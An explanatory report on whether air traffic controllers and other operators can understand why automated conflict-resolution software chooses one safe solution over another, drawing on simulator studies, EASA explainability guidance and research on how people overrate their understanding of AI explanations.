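# Can operators understand why an automated system chose its solution to a traffic conflict?

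## What is automated conflict-resolution advice, and what is there to understand about it?

Automated conflict-resolution advice is a software-generated recommendation for keeping two aircraft or two ships from passing too close to each other. In air traffic control, it is usually an instruction for a pilot, such as "turn left 15 degrees", and the controller decides whether to give it. Most conflicts have more than one safe solution, so researchers have asked whether the people who receive the advice can understand why the software chose the one it did. They have studied this mostly in simulator experiments with air traffic controllers, and less often with ships' officers, pilots and supervisors of uncrewed vehicles.

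### The controller's task

En-route controllers manage aircraft during climb, cruise and descent, each working a block of airspace called a sector. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as keeping aircraft apart, putting them in sequence and arranging handovers between sectors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, lists ensuring separation first among the duties of the controller who talks to pilots (*Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities*).

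In most en-route airspace, two aircraft are separated if they are at least 5 nautical miles (nm) apart horizontally or at least 1,000 feet apart vertically, so one may cross directly over the other with 1,000 feet between them. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, picture the rule as a puck-shaped zone around each aircraft that no other aircraft may enter. The minimum distances vary somewhat with location and altitude. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* allows 3 miles in certain lower airspace and requires 10 at or above about 60,000 feet.

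A conflict is a predicted breach of this minimum. A controller or a computer finds one by extending both flight paths to the closest point of approach, the moment when the aircraft are nearest each other. The distance between them then is the miss distance. *Conflict Detection*, an entry in the online aviation-safety reference SKYbrary, shows the calculation by hand. One aircraft is 100 nm from the point where two tracks cross and flies at 400 knots, so it gets there in 15 minutes. The other has 20 nm further to go but flies 60 knots faster, so it gains 1 nm every minute. When the first aircraft reaches the crossing point, the second is only 5 nm away, and the gap keeps shrinking for a while. The miss distance will be less than 5 nm, so the controller has to act.

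Choosing how to resolve a conflict takes judgement because every method has drawbacks. According to SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving*, a change of speed disturbs the flight least, but it takes time to work and the controller must keep checking on it. A change of heading (controllers call this vectoring) can solve nearly any conflict but usually makes the flight longer. Sending an aircraft straight to a later point on its route may shorten the flight, but it often needs the next sector's agreement and can create a new conflict with another aircraft.

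### Tools that detect and tools that propose

Most software that controllers use to keep aircraft separated detects conflicts but leaves controllers to solve them. SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)* distinguishes the main types of this software by how far ahead they check for conflicts.

| Tool | Usual look-ahead | What the controller gets |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term conflict alert | 1–2 minutes | A warning that a breach is imminent |
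| Tactical controller tool | 5–8 minutes | The predicted miss distance and, in some local versions, a suggested manoeuvre |
| Medium-term conflict detection | Up to 20–30 minutes | Potential conflicts, for planning |

The suggested manoeuvre in the middle row is a full advisory. SKYbrary gives the example "ACFT A should turn 10 degrees to the right", but doesn't name the centres that use such a feature. The "what-if" function falls between detection and advice. The controller enters an idea, and the computer checks it for conflicts. The American en-route system works this way. Under the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, the software predicts conflicts and tests trial plans, while the controller determines the solution, weighing direct routes, altitude changes, the effect on surrounding traffic and the preferences of airspace users.

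Europe's best-known plan to go further is at the Maastricht centre, which handles upper airspace for EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental air traffic organisation. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, the centre's current aids only detect conflicts. The planned system, ARGOS, would display the conflict-free solutions, propose the best of them and, in conditions such as quiet night traffic, carry them out itself. Other resolution tools are still research prototypes. Kent and colleagues are developing Agent Mallard, which so far issues instructions only in a simulated airspace, and the European Union's AWARE project has built an assistant that controllers tried out in Malmö in November 2025. After those trials, Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues interviewed nine controllers from several countries' services for *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced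 Air Traffic Control* (2026). Some came from units with no medium-term detection tool, where controllers work out in their heads where the traffic will go.

The FAA began rolling out SMART, a much-publicised $875 million AI system, on 21 September 2026, starting with three airports around Washington, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). SMART advises traffic managers, who look after the flow of traffic as a whole, on routes and schedules. The head of the company that builds it said in an interview for KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that controllers would still keep the aircraft separated. The distinction between managing flow and resolving conflicts may become less clear later. In April the US transportation secretary described a tool that would suggest a slight change of path to a controller an hour and a half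 or two hours before a conflict, according to AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*. For now, advice on how to resolve a particular conflict within the next few minutes is available only in some places, and nearly everything known about how controllers understand it comes from experiments.

### What an advisory contains, and who decides

A complete advisory specifies which aircraft should act, what type of manoeuvre it should make, in which direction, by how much, and when. There are many possible combinations. Kent and colleagues count about 70 headings for a single aircraft, in steps of 5 degrees, and 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. A usable advisory also needs some practical information. The AWARE tool records whether the next sector must agree to the manoeuvre, whether the controller will have to issue a second instruction later to put the aircraft back on its route,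 and how long the proposal stays valid, which is 30 seconds. The tool tests each candidate for starts immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds, and counts it as conflict-free only if all three stay clear.

Once the advisory is on the screen, the controller can accept it, adjust it (for example, by turning the aircraft 20 degrees instead of 15), or reject it and do something else. In some designs, the computer acts unless the controller vetoes the action in time. These arrangements correspond to adjacent levels on a ten-level scale in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998). At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 10 it acts without regard to the human.

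As automation increases, responsibility does not shift away from the controller at the same pace. In AWARE's advisory mode, the controller makes every decision and answers for it. In its execution mode, the software announces a manoeuvre, gives the controller a set period (30 seconds in the first experiments) to accept or reject it, and then transmits the instruction itself. Pérez-Castán and colleagues hold that formal responsibility stays with the controller even then. The controllers they interviewed overwhelmingly preferred the advisory mode, mainly because they expected to be blamed for whatever happened. Lawyers may see it differently. Hendrickx's slides on ARGOS, *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, report a legal analysis in which liability shifts from operators towards organisations and producers, and from negligence towards product defects. But as long as controllers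 answer for the outcome, they have a practical reason to want to know what they are approving.

### A worked example

Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same altitude at 480 knots (8 nm a minute). One is flying east and the other north, towards a point 40 nm ahead of each. They are 56.6 nm apart and would collide in five minutes. The controller decides to turn the northbound aircraft.

Seen from the eastbound aircraft, the northbound one approaches along a straight line that leads directly to the observer. A turn swings this line to one side. Because the two speeds are equal, the line always lies at right angles to the direction halfway between the two headings, and if one heading changes by an angle *t*, the halfway direction changes by *t*/2. The line of approach therefore swings by *t*/2 as well, and the aircraft miss each other by

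miss distance = 56.6 × sin(*t*/2).

A turn of 10 degrees gives 4.9 nm of separation, which is just too little. Fifteen degrees gives 7.4 nm and 20 degrees gives 9.8 nm. These figures assume an instant turn, steady speeds and no wind. The separation also depends on when the aircraft turns. If the controller waits two minutes, the aircraft are only 33.9 nm apart, and the same 15-degree turn gives 4.4 nm instead of 7.4 nm.

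The numbers so far show why the aircraft has to turn, why 10 degrees is not enough, and why it should not wait. They don't show which way it should turn, because the formula is the same for left and right. If the northbound aircraft turns 15 degrees left, towards the eastbound aircraft's present position, it passes behind it with 7.4 nm to spare, and if it turns 15 degrees right, it passes in front with the same distance to spare. The controller could also turn the eastbound aircraft either way with the same result, so four different turns give the same miss distance. A climb or descent of 1,000 feet by either aircraft would also work, provided it finished in time and the new level was free.

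Something other than the separation minimum has to decide between the solutions, and habit is one candidate. According to SKYbrary's *Basic Controller Techniques*, controllers usually handle crossing tracks by turning whichever aircraft will reach the crossing point second and aiming it at the first, so that it passes well behind. In this example the two would arrive together, so the habit favours passing behind but does not determine which aircraft should do so. SKYbrary's *Vectoring Geometry* adds that controllers prefer a turn that agrees with the planned route, since a flight that was going to turn left anyway loses little by turning left early. They also turn aircraft away from other traffic and from sector boundaries, and may turn an aircraft into the wind, which slows it and drops it further behind.

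The two turns also differ in ways that the miss distance doesn't show. On the figures above, the closest approach comes after about 4.4 minutes if the northbound aircraft turns left to pass behind, and after about 5.8 minutes if it passes in front, so the left turn ends the encounter sooner. If the northbound aircraft flies a little slower than predicted, the gap grows when it passes behind and shrinks when it passes in front. A cautious controller might well call that a safety reason, but it concerns how the prediction could be wrong, and nobody could infer it from the predicted distance of 7.4 nm.

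### What, whether it is safe, and why this one

An operator who looks at an advisory may want to know what the system proposes, whether the proposal is safe, or why the system chose it over the alternatives. The screen shows the proposal, which here is to turn the northbound aircraft 15 degrees left now. Whether the turn is safe depends on the traffic, and the operator can check it with the arithmetic above or an ordinary detection tool, without knowing how the software works. Why the software chose left over right depends on how it ranks safe solutions, and the operator can't determine that ranking with certainty from the traffic alone.

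Pérez-Castán and colleagues illustrate the difference with a case from the AWARE project. They took recorded traffic over Switzerland from July 2025 and shifted some entry times to create conflicts. In one of these, an aircraft cruising at 37,000 feet and another descending towards it from 39,000 feet would pass 1.5 nm apart in two minutes. The tool evaluated nine manoeuvres and rejected seven, six of them because of a third aircraft at 38,000 feet. The other two sent the cruising aircraft straight to a later point on its route, either the second one ahead or the third. Both were free of conflicts, needed the next sector's agreement and required no follow-up instruction. The tool ranked the route to the second point higher because it departed less from the planned route.

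That preference comes last in a fixed order of criteria. The tool looks first for solutions that create no later conflicts and little extra work for the controller, then for savings in fuel or distance, then for the smallest change of level, then for the aircraft with more room before the closest point of approach, and finally for the fewest route points skipped. A controller who knew the third aircraft's position could work out why most of the alternatives had failed, but would also have to know the order of criteria to explain the final choice. If a controller asks why the tool did not suggest a 15-degree turn, the answer is that this version cannot propose heading or speed changes.

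Other designers build in different aims. Hendrickx's slides list requirements for ARGOS that include flying direct to the sector exit, climbing early, descending late and keeping solutions stable. The required distance also grows with the look-ahead, from 5 nm now to 6 nm one minute ahead and 8 nm eight minutes ahead. In the worked example, an 11-degree turn would give 5.4 nm, which meets the legal minimum. A system with those requirements would reject it because the closest approach is several minutes away, when more than 6 nm is required. A controller who knew only the legal minimum would think the larger turn excessive. Two well-made systems could therefore give different but safe advice for the same traffic.

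Controllers do ask for reasons of this kind. When there is time to assess a proposal, the nine controllers interviewed for AWARE wanted to know, for instance, why the tool had picked a vertical solution over a horizontal one, and whether it would cause another conflict. The window they saw in the trial displayed the chosen manoeuvre beside the aircraft's label, with one mouse button to accept it and the other to cancel. Kent and colleagues expect Agent Mallard to do better, because each of its decisions traces back to a tactic that controllers recognise. Their early walkthroughs with UK controllers suggest that its behaviour agrees with expert reasoning. A separate test is needed to find out whether a controller at work could say why it had picked one tactic over another.

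## What counts as understanding why, and how can it be tested?

A controller understands why a system chose a solution if the controller knows what made it rank above the other safe solutions. In the Swiss conflict from the AWARE project, the deciding factor was a smaller departure from the planned route. Researchers can't observe this knowledge directly, so they either ask controllers how well they understand or give them a task that understanding should help them do better. Both methods can go wrong by measuring something that often accompanies understanding instead of understanding itself.

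### Understanding, agreement, acceptance and trust

Operators agree with an advisory when they judge it a good solution, and accept it when they carry it out, unchanged or with small changes. Trust is a willingness to rely on the system, including when the operator hasn't checked its advice. Agreement, acceptance and trust can each occur alone, but they usually go together with understanding, because a controller who sees a good reason for a turn will probably like it, issue it and think better of the tool.

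In the right-angle conflict described earlier, suppose the software advises turning the northbound aircraft 15 degrees left. One controller knows that the software picked this turn because it adds the least distance, and also knows that the software has no weather data and that there is a storm to the left. This controller understands the advice but thinks it is poor, rejects it and trusts the tool less. A second controller agrees that the left turn is the best solution but doesn't understand the advice, because they can't say how the software arrived at it. This controller has also distrusted the tool since an earlier mistake, and never issues the turn because the pilot asks to climb, which solves the conflict.

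A third controller would have preferred a climb, doesn't see why the software recommended a turn, and never relies on the software. But the turn is safe and several other pilots are calling, so the controller issues it, accepting the advice without understanding it or trusting the software. A fourth controller has relied on the software for years. Today's advice seems clumsy and makes no sense to this controller, who rejects it but still trusts the software in general.

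Studies outside aviation show that acceptance is weak evidence of understanding. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), a randomised experiment, 96.9% of the people who passed a comprehension check consented to a privacy policy, as did 97.3% of those who failed it. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people relied on an AI in most cases when the researchers hid key information from them, with or without explanations. More explanation does not always increase trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals, found that people trusted a reliable system less with full explanations than with none.

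### Transparency, explainability and the European rules

A screen can show a great deal about a system without helping anyone to understand its choices. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, therefore separate transparency from explainability (ATCOs are air traffic controllers). Their table comes to this:

| | Transparency | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
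| Task | Reveal internal processes, such as the algorithm and its parameters | Make processes and outputs understandable |
| Questions | What is the system doing? How does it work? | Why did it do that? Why not something else? |
| Purpose | Visibility into the system | Clarity and usability for the user |

A tool that displays the workings of a neural network too complex for controllers to follow is transparent without being explainable. As an example of a tool that is explainable without being transparent, Fennedy and colleagues imagine one that reports that flight paths will converge at 30,000 feet in five minutes but does not reveal its internal logic. This example is hard to reconcile with their statement that explainability builds on transparency. The tool's report also explains only why it raised an alarm. To explain an advisory, the tool would have to answer "Why not something else?",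 the last question in the table.

In its Concept Paper Issue 02 of March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as the capability to give a person information on how an AI application produces its results. The information must be understandable, reliable and relevant, with the right amount of detail and at the right time. EASA divides explainability by audience. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who want details of the system's inner workings. Operational explainability is for pilots and controllers, who need to anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has done.

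Two of the paper's objectives are directly relevant to conflict advice. Under EXP-12, the person who receives an explanation must be able to use it to assess whether the decision is appropriate. EASA suggests that the explanation might include the system's goal, the weight it gave to each factor, and any trade-offs, such as between economy and risk. Under EXP-17, the developer must ensure that the explanation is valid, but EASA does not suggest how.

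These objectives are still guidance. On 10 November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as its response to the European Union's AI Act. They form a general framework, and a second proposal will connect it to the existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) dated the second proposal to 2026, but EASA's (2026) summary for a September conference lists only the first. In June 2026 the agency also published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error and which researchers have often used for conflict resolution. EASA took comments until 12 August, and its consultation page still lists the issue as proposed.

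An engineer can check parts of EASA's definition without involving users, for example by timing an explanation or comparing it with the software's records. But whether an explanation is understandable depends on the reader, and EXP-12 depends on what the reader can then do with it. Finding out whether a system meets the standard therefore requires testing its users. Even a correct explanation doesn't guarantee that readers will understand it or be able to use it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave 51 people explanations that were correct by construction, and only 23 could then predict at least 80% of a simulated AI's decisions.

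### Asking operators to rate their understanding

The quickest test is a questionnaire. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) describes simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. An automated agent handled routine traffic and proposed a change of heading when it found a conflict. The researchers recorded how closely controllers followed the advice. A controller could accept it as given, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the same aircraft the other way, or change its altitude instead. In Sweden, the controller could also reject the advice.

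As soon as the controller responded, the simulator paused so the controller could give three ratings. One was agreement, from 0 to 100. For the other two, the controller rated statements on a six-point scale from "disagree highly" to "agree highly". "The system solved the conflict the same way I would have" measured conformance, and "I can understand why the system suggested that solution" measured advisory understanding.

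In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024) measured understanding with two statements, each rated from 1 to 5. Their 21 experts and students watched a conflict develop, studied a proposed solution for up to a minute and drew the solution they would choose themselves. They then rated "The solution was easy to understand" and "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated", and answered a separate yes-or-no question about agreement. A clear drawing of the turn may be enough for a high score on the first statement, but only the second concerns the reason for the solution. If a new display made the reason clearer but cluttered the picture, the two scores could move in opposite directions, and a single question about "understanding" would not show this.

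The same distinction applies outside aviation. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), researchers asked people to rate separately how well they understood an AI's recommendations for cooking an egg and how well they understood the way the machine worked. Explanations raised both ratings by a little over half a point.

Such items take seconds to answer, and each controller can rate many advisories, so researchers can compare one person's answers across different displays. The answers also show when a controller feels confused, which matters because that controller is likely to look again or ask a colleague.

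High ratings are harder to interpret. If most people already choose the top of the scale, a better explanation can't raise the ratings much. In the easier conflicts, Hurter's participants gave an average rating of 4.3 out of 5 for understanding why the system had generated the solution. Politeness may also raise scores, since controllers who have volunteered to try a prototype may not want to mark it down. Experienced professionals may not want to admit that a conflict between two aircraft puzzled them. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* reports that researchers increasingly criticise self-report scales for unreliability, bias and misread questions.

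The item's wording is also a problem. People often say "I can understand why you did that" to mean that something was reasonable, so some controllers will give the item a high score because they agree with the advice. Others will answer an easier question than the researcher intended. In the right-angle conflict, a controller who sees why a turn is needed could honestly give a score of 6 out of 6 without knowing why the software chose a left turn over a right turn.

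When a study measures everything with ratings, it is difficult to separate understanding from a generally good impression. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding AI-written text to visual explanations raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust. People may have understood more, or they may just have liked the version with text. The order of the questions also matters, because a question about reasons can make people notice something they had missed. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) sensibly has participants accept or reject the recommendation first, then answer questions with right and wrong answers, and finally rate how well they understood.

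### Testing what operators can do

Hurter and colleagues distinguish three levels of explanation: those that describe a system, those that let users predict its output, and those that let users correct its errors. They considered only the first level achievable at the time. Performance tests, which have right answers, can still show whether operators reach a higher level than the designers aimed for.

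To see how the tests work, suppose the software in the right-angle example considers only 15-degree turns. It discards any turn that would leave less than 5 nm between the aircraft, then picks the remaining turn that adds the least distance. The northbound flight's planned route bends left after the crossing, while the eastbound flight continues straight, so the software turns the northbound aircraft left. A controller who doesn't know how the software ranks turns might suppose that it chose this one to take the northbound aircraft behind the eastbound one, as controllers usually do, and that explanation would fit the advice equally well.

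One test is to ask the controller to predict the software's next advisory, which researchers call forward simulation. The new conflict has to be one where the rival accounts lead to different predictions. For instance, the northbound aircraft could be 1 nm nearer the crossing, with everything else unchanged. A controller acting from habit would now turn the eastbound aircraft, which arrives second, so that it passes behind. The software would still turn the northbound aircraft left, because that turn leaves 6.6 nm between the aircraft and still adds the least distance. A controller who predicts this has probably learned something about the software that ordinary practice doesn't teach. But with four possible turns, a random guess is right one time in four, so the test needs many conflicts. Even a perfect score proves only that the controller's rule and the software's rule give the same answers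 in the traffic tested.

One test is to ask controllers what change would alter the software's advice. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, describe this test, counterfactual simulation, as predicting how a model responds when its inputs change. In the example, at least two changes would make the software drop the left turn. If the northbound aircraft were a little over 3 nm nearer the crossing, the turn would leave less than 5 nm. If that aircraft's planned route bent right, a right turn would add less distance. The first answer takes only geometry, and a controller could find it with an ordinary detection tool. Giving the second shows that the controller knows how the software ranks safe turns. Experimenters can score both answers by changing the input and rerunning the software, even if they can't read its inner workings.

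**Naming the deciding factor** is the task that comes closest to the question "why this one?" A correct answer shows that the controller could explain the reason to a colleague or an investigator. The researcher needs a record of what actually determined the system's choice. A tool that applies criteria in a fixed order, as AWARE does, can provide one, but for a neural network there may be only an estimate. Comparing the answer with the on-screen explanation would test only whether the controller had read it.

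People who predict a system's decisions well can't always name the rule behind them. Of the 23 people in the study by Baer and colleagues who predicted at least 80% of decisions from correct explanations, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have learned a shortcut, and others may have known the rule but couldn't put it into words. Open-ended answers are also hard to mark. Two coders working separately agreed on 86.5% of them before they discussed the rest.

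To test whether operators can **detect wrong advice**, the experimenter includes some bad advisories and counts how many they catch. This is close to what EXP-12 requires. But a controller can catch an unsafe turn from the miss distance alone, so to test whether operators understand the reasons, the advice must look safe and the fault must lie in how the software chose it. In the example, the software might hold an out-of-date route for the northbound flight and turn it left because of a bend that no longer exists. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, avoided this problem by using exam questions that most participants could not solve, so they had to depend on what the AI told them.

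One way to test understanding is to stop the simulator, hide the screen and ask the controller a question, such as which way the northbound flight's route bends. A right answer proves that the controller noticed and remembered this fact, but not that the controller knew the software had used it. A controller who answers wrongly may have understood the advice and then forgotten the detail. *Learning from How Users Interpret* removed each explanation before asking about it, and acknowledges that its scores reflect short-term memory as well as comprehension.

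### When people only feel that they understand

In the last two years, several experiments have compared what people feel they understand with what they can do. Most participants were members of the public and the tasks did not involve aircraft, but these studies are the best evidence on how far to trust people's ratings of their own understanding.

Baer and colleagues recruited 200 people with university degrees to learn how a simulated AI sorted wavy lines into two classes. The AI's decision depended on a small peak or valley somewhere in each line, and a coloured band showed where to look. One group saw the band in the right place. For the others, the researchers moved it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the peak or valley. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted 20 more decisions. Those with correct bands got 69% right on average, while the two groups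 with the worst bands got 54% and 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet 40% and 37% of these two groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with correct bands.

Participants also rated how satisfying, detailed, complete and helpful the explanations were. These ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match) but weakly with test scores (0.24 at most). They seem to reflect a general impression of the explanation. The ratings followed performance to some extent among people who had correct explanations and predicted well, but hardly at all among everyone else, so they were least useful for finding the people who needed help.

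An explanation is faithful if it states what determined the choice, and plausible if it sounds or looks right. The misplaced bands were plausible but not faithful. In the AWARE example, the tool could have told the controller that it chose the direct route to avoid the third aircraft. The controller could check on the screen that the route did avoid it. But the rejected direct route avoided it too, so the tool must have chosen between them for another reason. A controller who believed the explanation might report complete understanding and then fail to predict the tool's next choice between two safe routes.

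People may even prefer the less faithful explanation. Palod and colleagues showed one language model's answers to five groups of 25 people. One group also saw the model's "reasoning trace", the text it produced on the way to its answer. Another saw an argument for the answer that a different model wrote afterwards. Participants judged the argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, and the trace in only 56.5%. Traces are not fully faithful either, but the model that wrote the argument had played no part in producing the answer. People who read the argument accepted more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation (74% against 60%). They also accepted slightly more of the wrong ones (58% against 54%), though this difference is small for groups of this size.

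An explanation may satisfy people even when it contains no information. Psychologists call such explanations placebic. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 Americans practise choosing the best age to start drawing a state pension. A third got informative feedback, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to raise the monthly payments. Another third read only that filing at 70 would bring the person the most benefits in the long run. The rest got no explanation. In a later test, the informed group was wrong by 2.5 years on average, the placebic group by 3.1 and the group without explanations by 2.9. The informed and placebic groups were equally satisfied with the AI. It is less certain whether they felt equally well informed, because their ratings of how much the explanations had helped were neither clearly different nor clearly equal.

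Placebic explanations are easy to write for conflict advice. "Turn left 15 degrees to maintain separation" sounds like a reason, but in the right-angle example all four turns maintain separation equally well. An experiment that compares a real explanation only with a blank screen can't show whether operators responded to the content or to the presence of text. Adding a group that reads placebic explanations would distinguish the two. Lukassen and colleagues included such a control and concluded that the presence of text raised confidence more than its content did. But the readers in that study were language models, so it is useful as a guide to method and provides little evidence about people.

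*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes this illusion in much older experiments by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, in which people felt they knew how zips and bicycles worked until they had to explain them in detail. In 2021, Chromik and colleagues found the same illusion with AI. People felt they understood a system after reading its explanations but predicted its decisions poorly. Shymanski and colleagues add that these people rated their understanding lower after the prediction test. Asking controllers to rate their understanding before and after a few prediction questions would therefore be an easy way to check for the illusion. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out that explanations themselves also mislead through what they leave out.

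People do not always overestimate their understanding. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026), a study with ten participants, most understood a display of their diabetes risk better than they thought. The researchers suggest that this depends on how complex the interface is and how simple its claims are. Controllers may differ from all these groups because they know their traffic well. That knowledge could help them notice an empty or false reason, but it could also make them more overconfident, since an experienced controller can think of a good reason for almost any safe turn and may mistake it for the software's.

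## What do operators need to know to follow a recommendation?

Controllers have far too little time to read a complete account of how a system arrived at an advisory, so designers must pick a few facts to show. Researchers have interviewed controllers about which facts matter and watched them try to make sense of software as it directs traffic.

### When controllers want a reason

Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, three of them instructors, in video sessions of two to three and a half hours. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system had found a conflict and advised turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. The researchers then went through eleven goals a controller might have in this situation and asked whether an explanation would be needed for each.

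| The controller's goal | Who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Write a report on what they did and why | All 8 |
| Tell a supervisor why the action was the safest | 7 |
| Learn new ways to resolve conflicts | 6 |
| Find out why two similar conflicts got different advice | 6 |
| Check that the advice is safe | Strong demand |
| Check for bias, such as favouring higher aircraft | Strong demand |
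| Settle a disagreement with the system | Half |
| Improve the advice with a small change | Half |
| Weigh the effect on another sector | Half |
| Decide whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 1, and 2 more on request |
| Confirm advice they already agree with | 1, on request |

Controllers most wanted an explanation when they had to account for a decision to someone else, and least wanted one when they already agreed with the advice. One saw no need for an explanation after rejecting an advisory, while another thought it could change the decision completely, because the AI might have detected something the controller had missed. Whether the explanation is useful depends on the reason it gives. It is worth reading if the software chose a left turn because of traffic the controller overlooked, but a controller who rejected the turn because of a storm loses nothing by ignoring an explanation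 that it saves a mile.

How many people want an explanation is a poor guide to how much it matters. When the eight controllers ranked the goals by importance, safety came first, with a median rank of 1.5, and reports and supervisors came last, at 9.25 and 9.5. One controller thought that such tasks suited managers better. A designer who relied on the first two rows of the table would therefore focus on paperwork. The differences in ranking were not statistically significant (p = .098), but with only eight people, that is weak evidence that the goals matter equally. The controllers were also predicting what they would want from a system they had never used.

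Interviews by Fennedy and colleagues give little support to their view that explanations can build trust. Five of the eight controllers did not want an explanation when they doubted a new system. One of them pointed out that a person who distrusts the system will probably distrust its explanations too.

The controllers' suggestions for what to display included safety margins and the rule for deciding which aircraft has to move. One controller proposed a short message saying that aircraft A on one heading was now clear of aircraft B on another. That would be quick to read, but in the right-angle conflict it would be a placebic explanation, because it would be true of all four possible turns and so wouldn't explain why the system chose one of them.

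### The rules that controllers already have

Controllers compare advice with their own ways of resolving conflicts. Kirwan and Flynn (2002) studied these for CORA, a conflict-resolution assistant that EUROCONTROL was developing. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) summarises their findings. Controllers tend to resolve conflicts between pairs of aircraft, even when more than two are involved. Under high workload, they generally prefer to act at once so that they don't have to watch the conflict develop, and they often leave larger margins.

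De Rooij and colleagues also observed two controllers at the Maastricht centre for two hours each. Most conflicts there are routine, and controllers resolve them with standard solutions they remember from training and experience. They find right-angle conflicts easy and usually send the slower aircraft behind the faster one.

A rule like this makes some advice surprising. In the running example both aircraft fly at 480 knots, so the rule favours neither. If the eastbound aircraft flew at 450 knots instead, a controller would expect it to turn and pass behind. The software from the earlier tests, which ranks safe turns by added distance, would still turn the northbound aircraft left, because that turn keeps the two 6 nm apart and adds little distance to a route that bends left anyway. The controller would want to know why the faster aircraft has to give way, and the miss distance alone would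 not explain that.

Controllers also differ in what surprises them. Guleria (2024), in *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, recorded eight controllers resolving conflicts in a simulated Singapore sector and found that each had a distinct strategy, especially in the direction and size of turns. Their choices depended partly on how close the conflict was to the sector boundary and which aircraft would get there first. *A knowledge‐based conflict resolution tool for en‐route air traffic controllers* (2008) describes software that uses a decision tree built from controllers' knowledge in the research literature. Using controllers' rules could make the software's reasons familiar, but a controller whose habits differ from those in the tree may still need an explanation.

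A British study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), let controllers apply their own rules to software as it worked. The controllers thought aloud while two programs directed traffic in a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules and plans no further than its next instruction, while Falcon searches for the best plans for many aircraft together. For both programs, the screen highlighted the traffic that limits what a selected aircraft can safely and efficiently do. For Falcon, it also showed the planned paths.

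The highlighting helped the controllers diagnose a fault in Hawk. Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one behind might catch up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which the controllers called "basically nothing". At 12 knots, the faster aircraft gains 1 nm every five minutes, so from 10 nm behind it would need 25 minutes to come within 5 nm. An unnecessary instruction could have many causes, but seeing which aircraft Hawk had marked let the controllers trace the problem to its excessive caution about slow catch-ups.

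In another case, Hawk kept an aircraft on an assigned heading when the controllers thought it could return to its own navigation, and they couldn't work out why. The highlighting showed them which traffic Hawk took into account, but not what Hawk was waiting for.

Falcon displayed more and was harder to understand. It starts with the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector and finds the traffic that affects it. Then it adds the traffic that affects those aircraft and works out plans for the whole group at once. The controllers valued seeing complete plans but found them a lot to interpret. One possible reason, based on Kirwan and Flynn's finding, is that a controller who considers aircraft in pairs may look for the one aircraft that made a turn necessary, even though the turn makes sense only as part of a plan for five aircraft.

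Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They do not report how many controllers took part, or whether anyone checked the controllers' diagnoses against how the programs actually worked. The controllers were observing and had no traffic of their own to handle. The study is good evidence that experts can reason from the relevant aircraft, but it can't show how often they reason correctly.

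### What an explanation could contain

Working controllers may want less information than observers do. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues, 2022) reports on TAPAS, a European project that tested an AI tool for conflict resolution. Spanish controllers used the tool for three days with simulated traffic in two high-altitude sectors controlled from Madrid. A table displayed details of each conflict and a ranked list of solutions, and the controllers could hide any columns they didn't need.

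The operators expected to keep only a few pieces of information: which flights were in conflict, how soon, how close they would come, the best solution, and where or when the aircraft should return to its planned route. They preferred to see one solution by default, with the option to look for more. Most thought more information would not have helped them understand better, because they often had little time and could rely on their experience for the rest. Valle and colleagues concluded that seeing a solution's effect before deciding on it was more valuable than an explanation.

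This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the conflict tool did not explain how the AI chose its solutions. Its designers had decided to display the facts of the conflict instead. The controllers could judge whether those facts were enough to work with, but not whether a good explanation would have added anything. Still, their short list gives designers a reason not to display everything.

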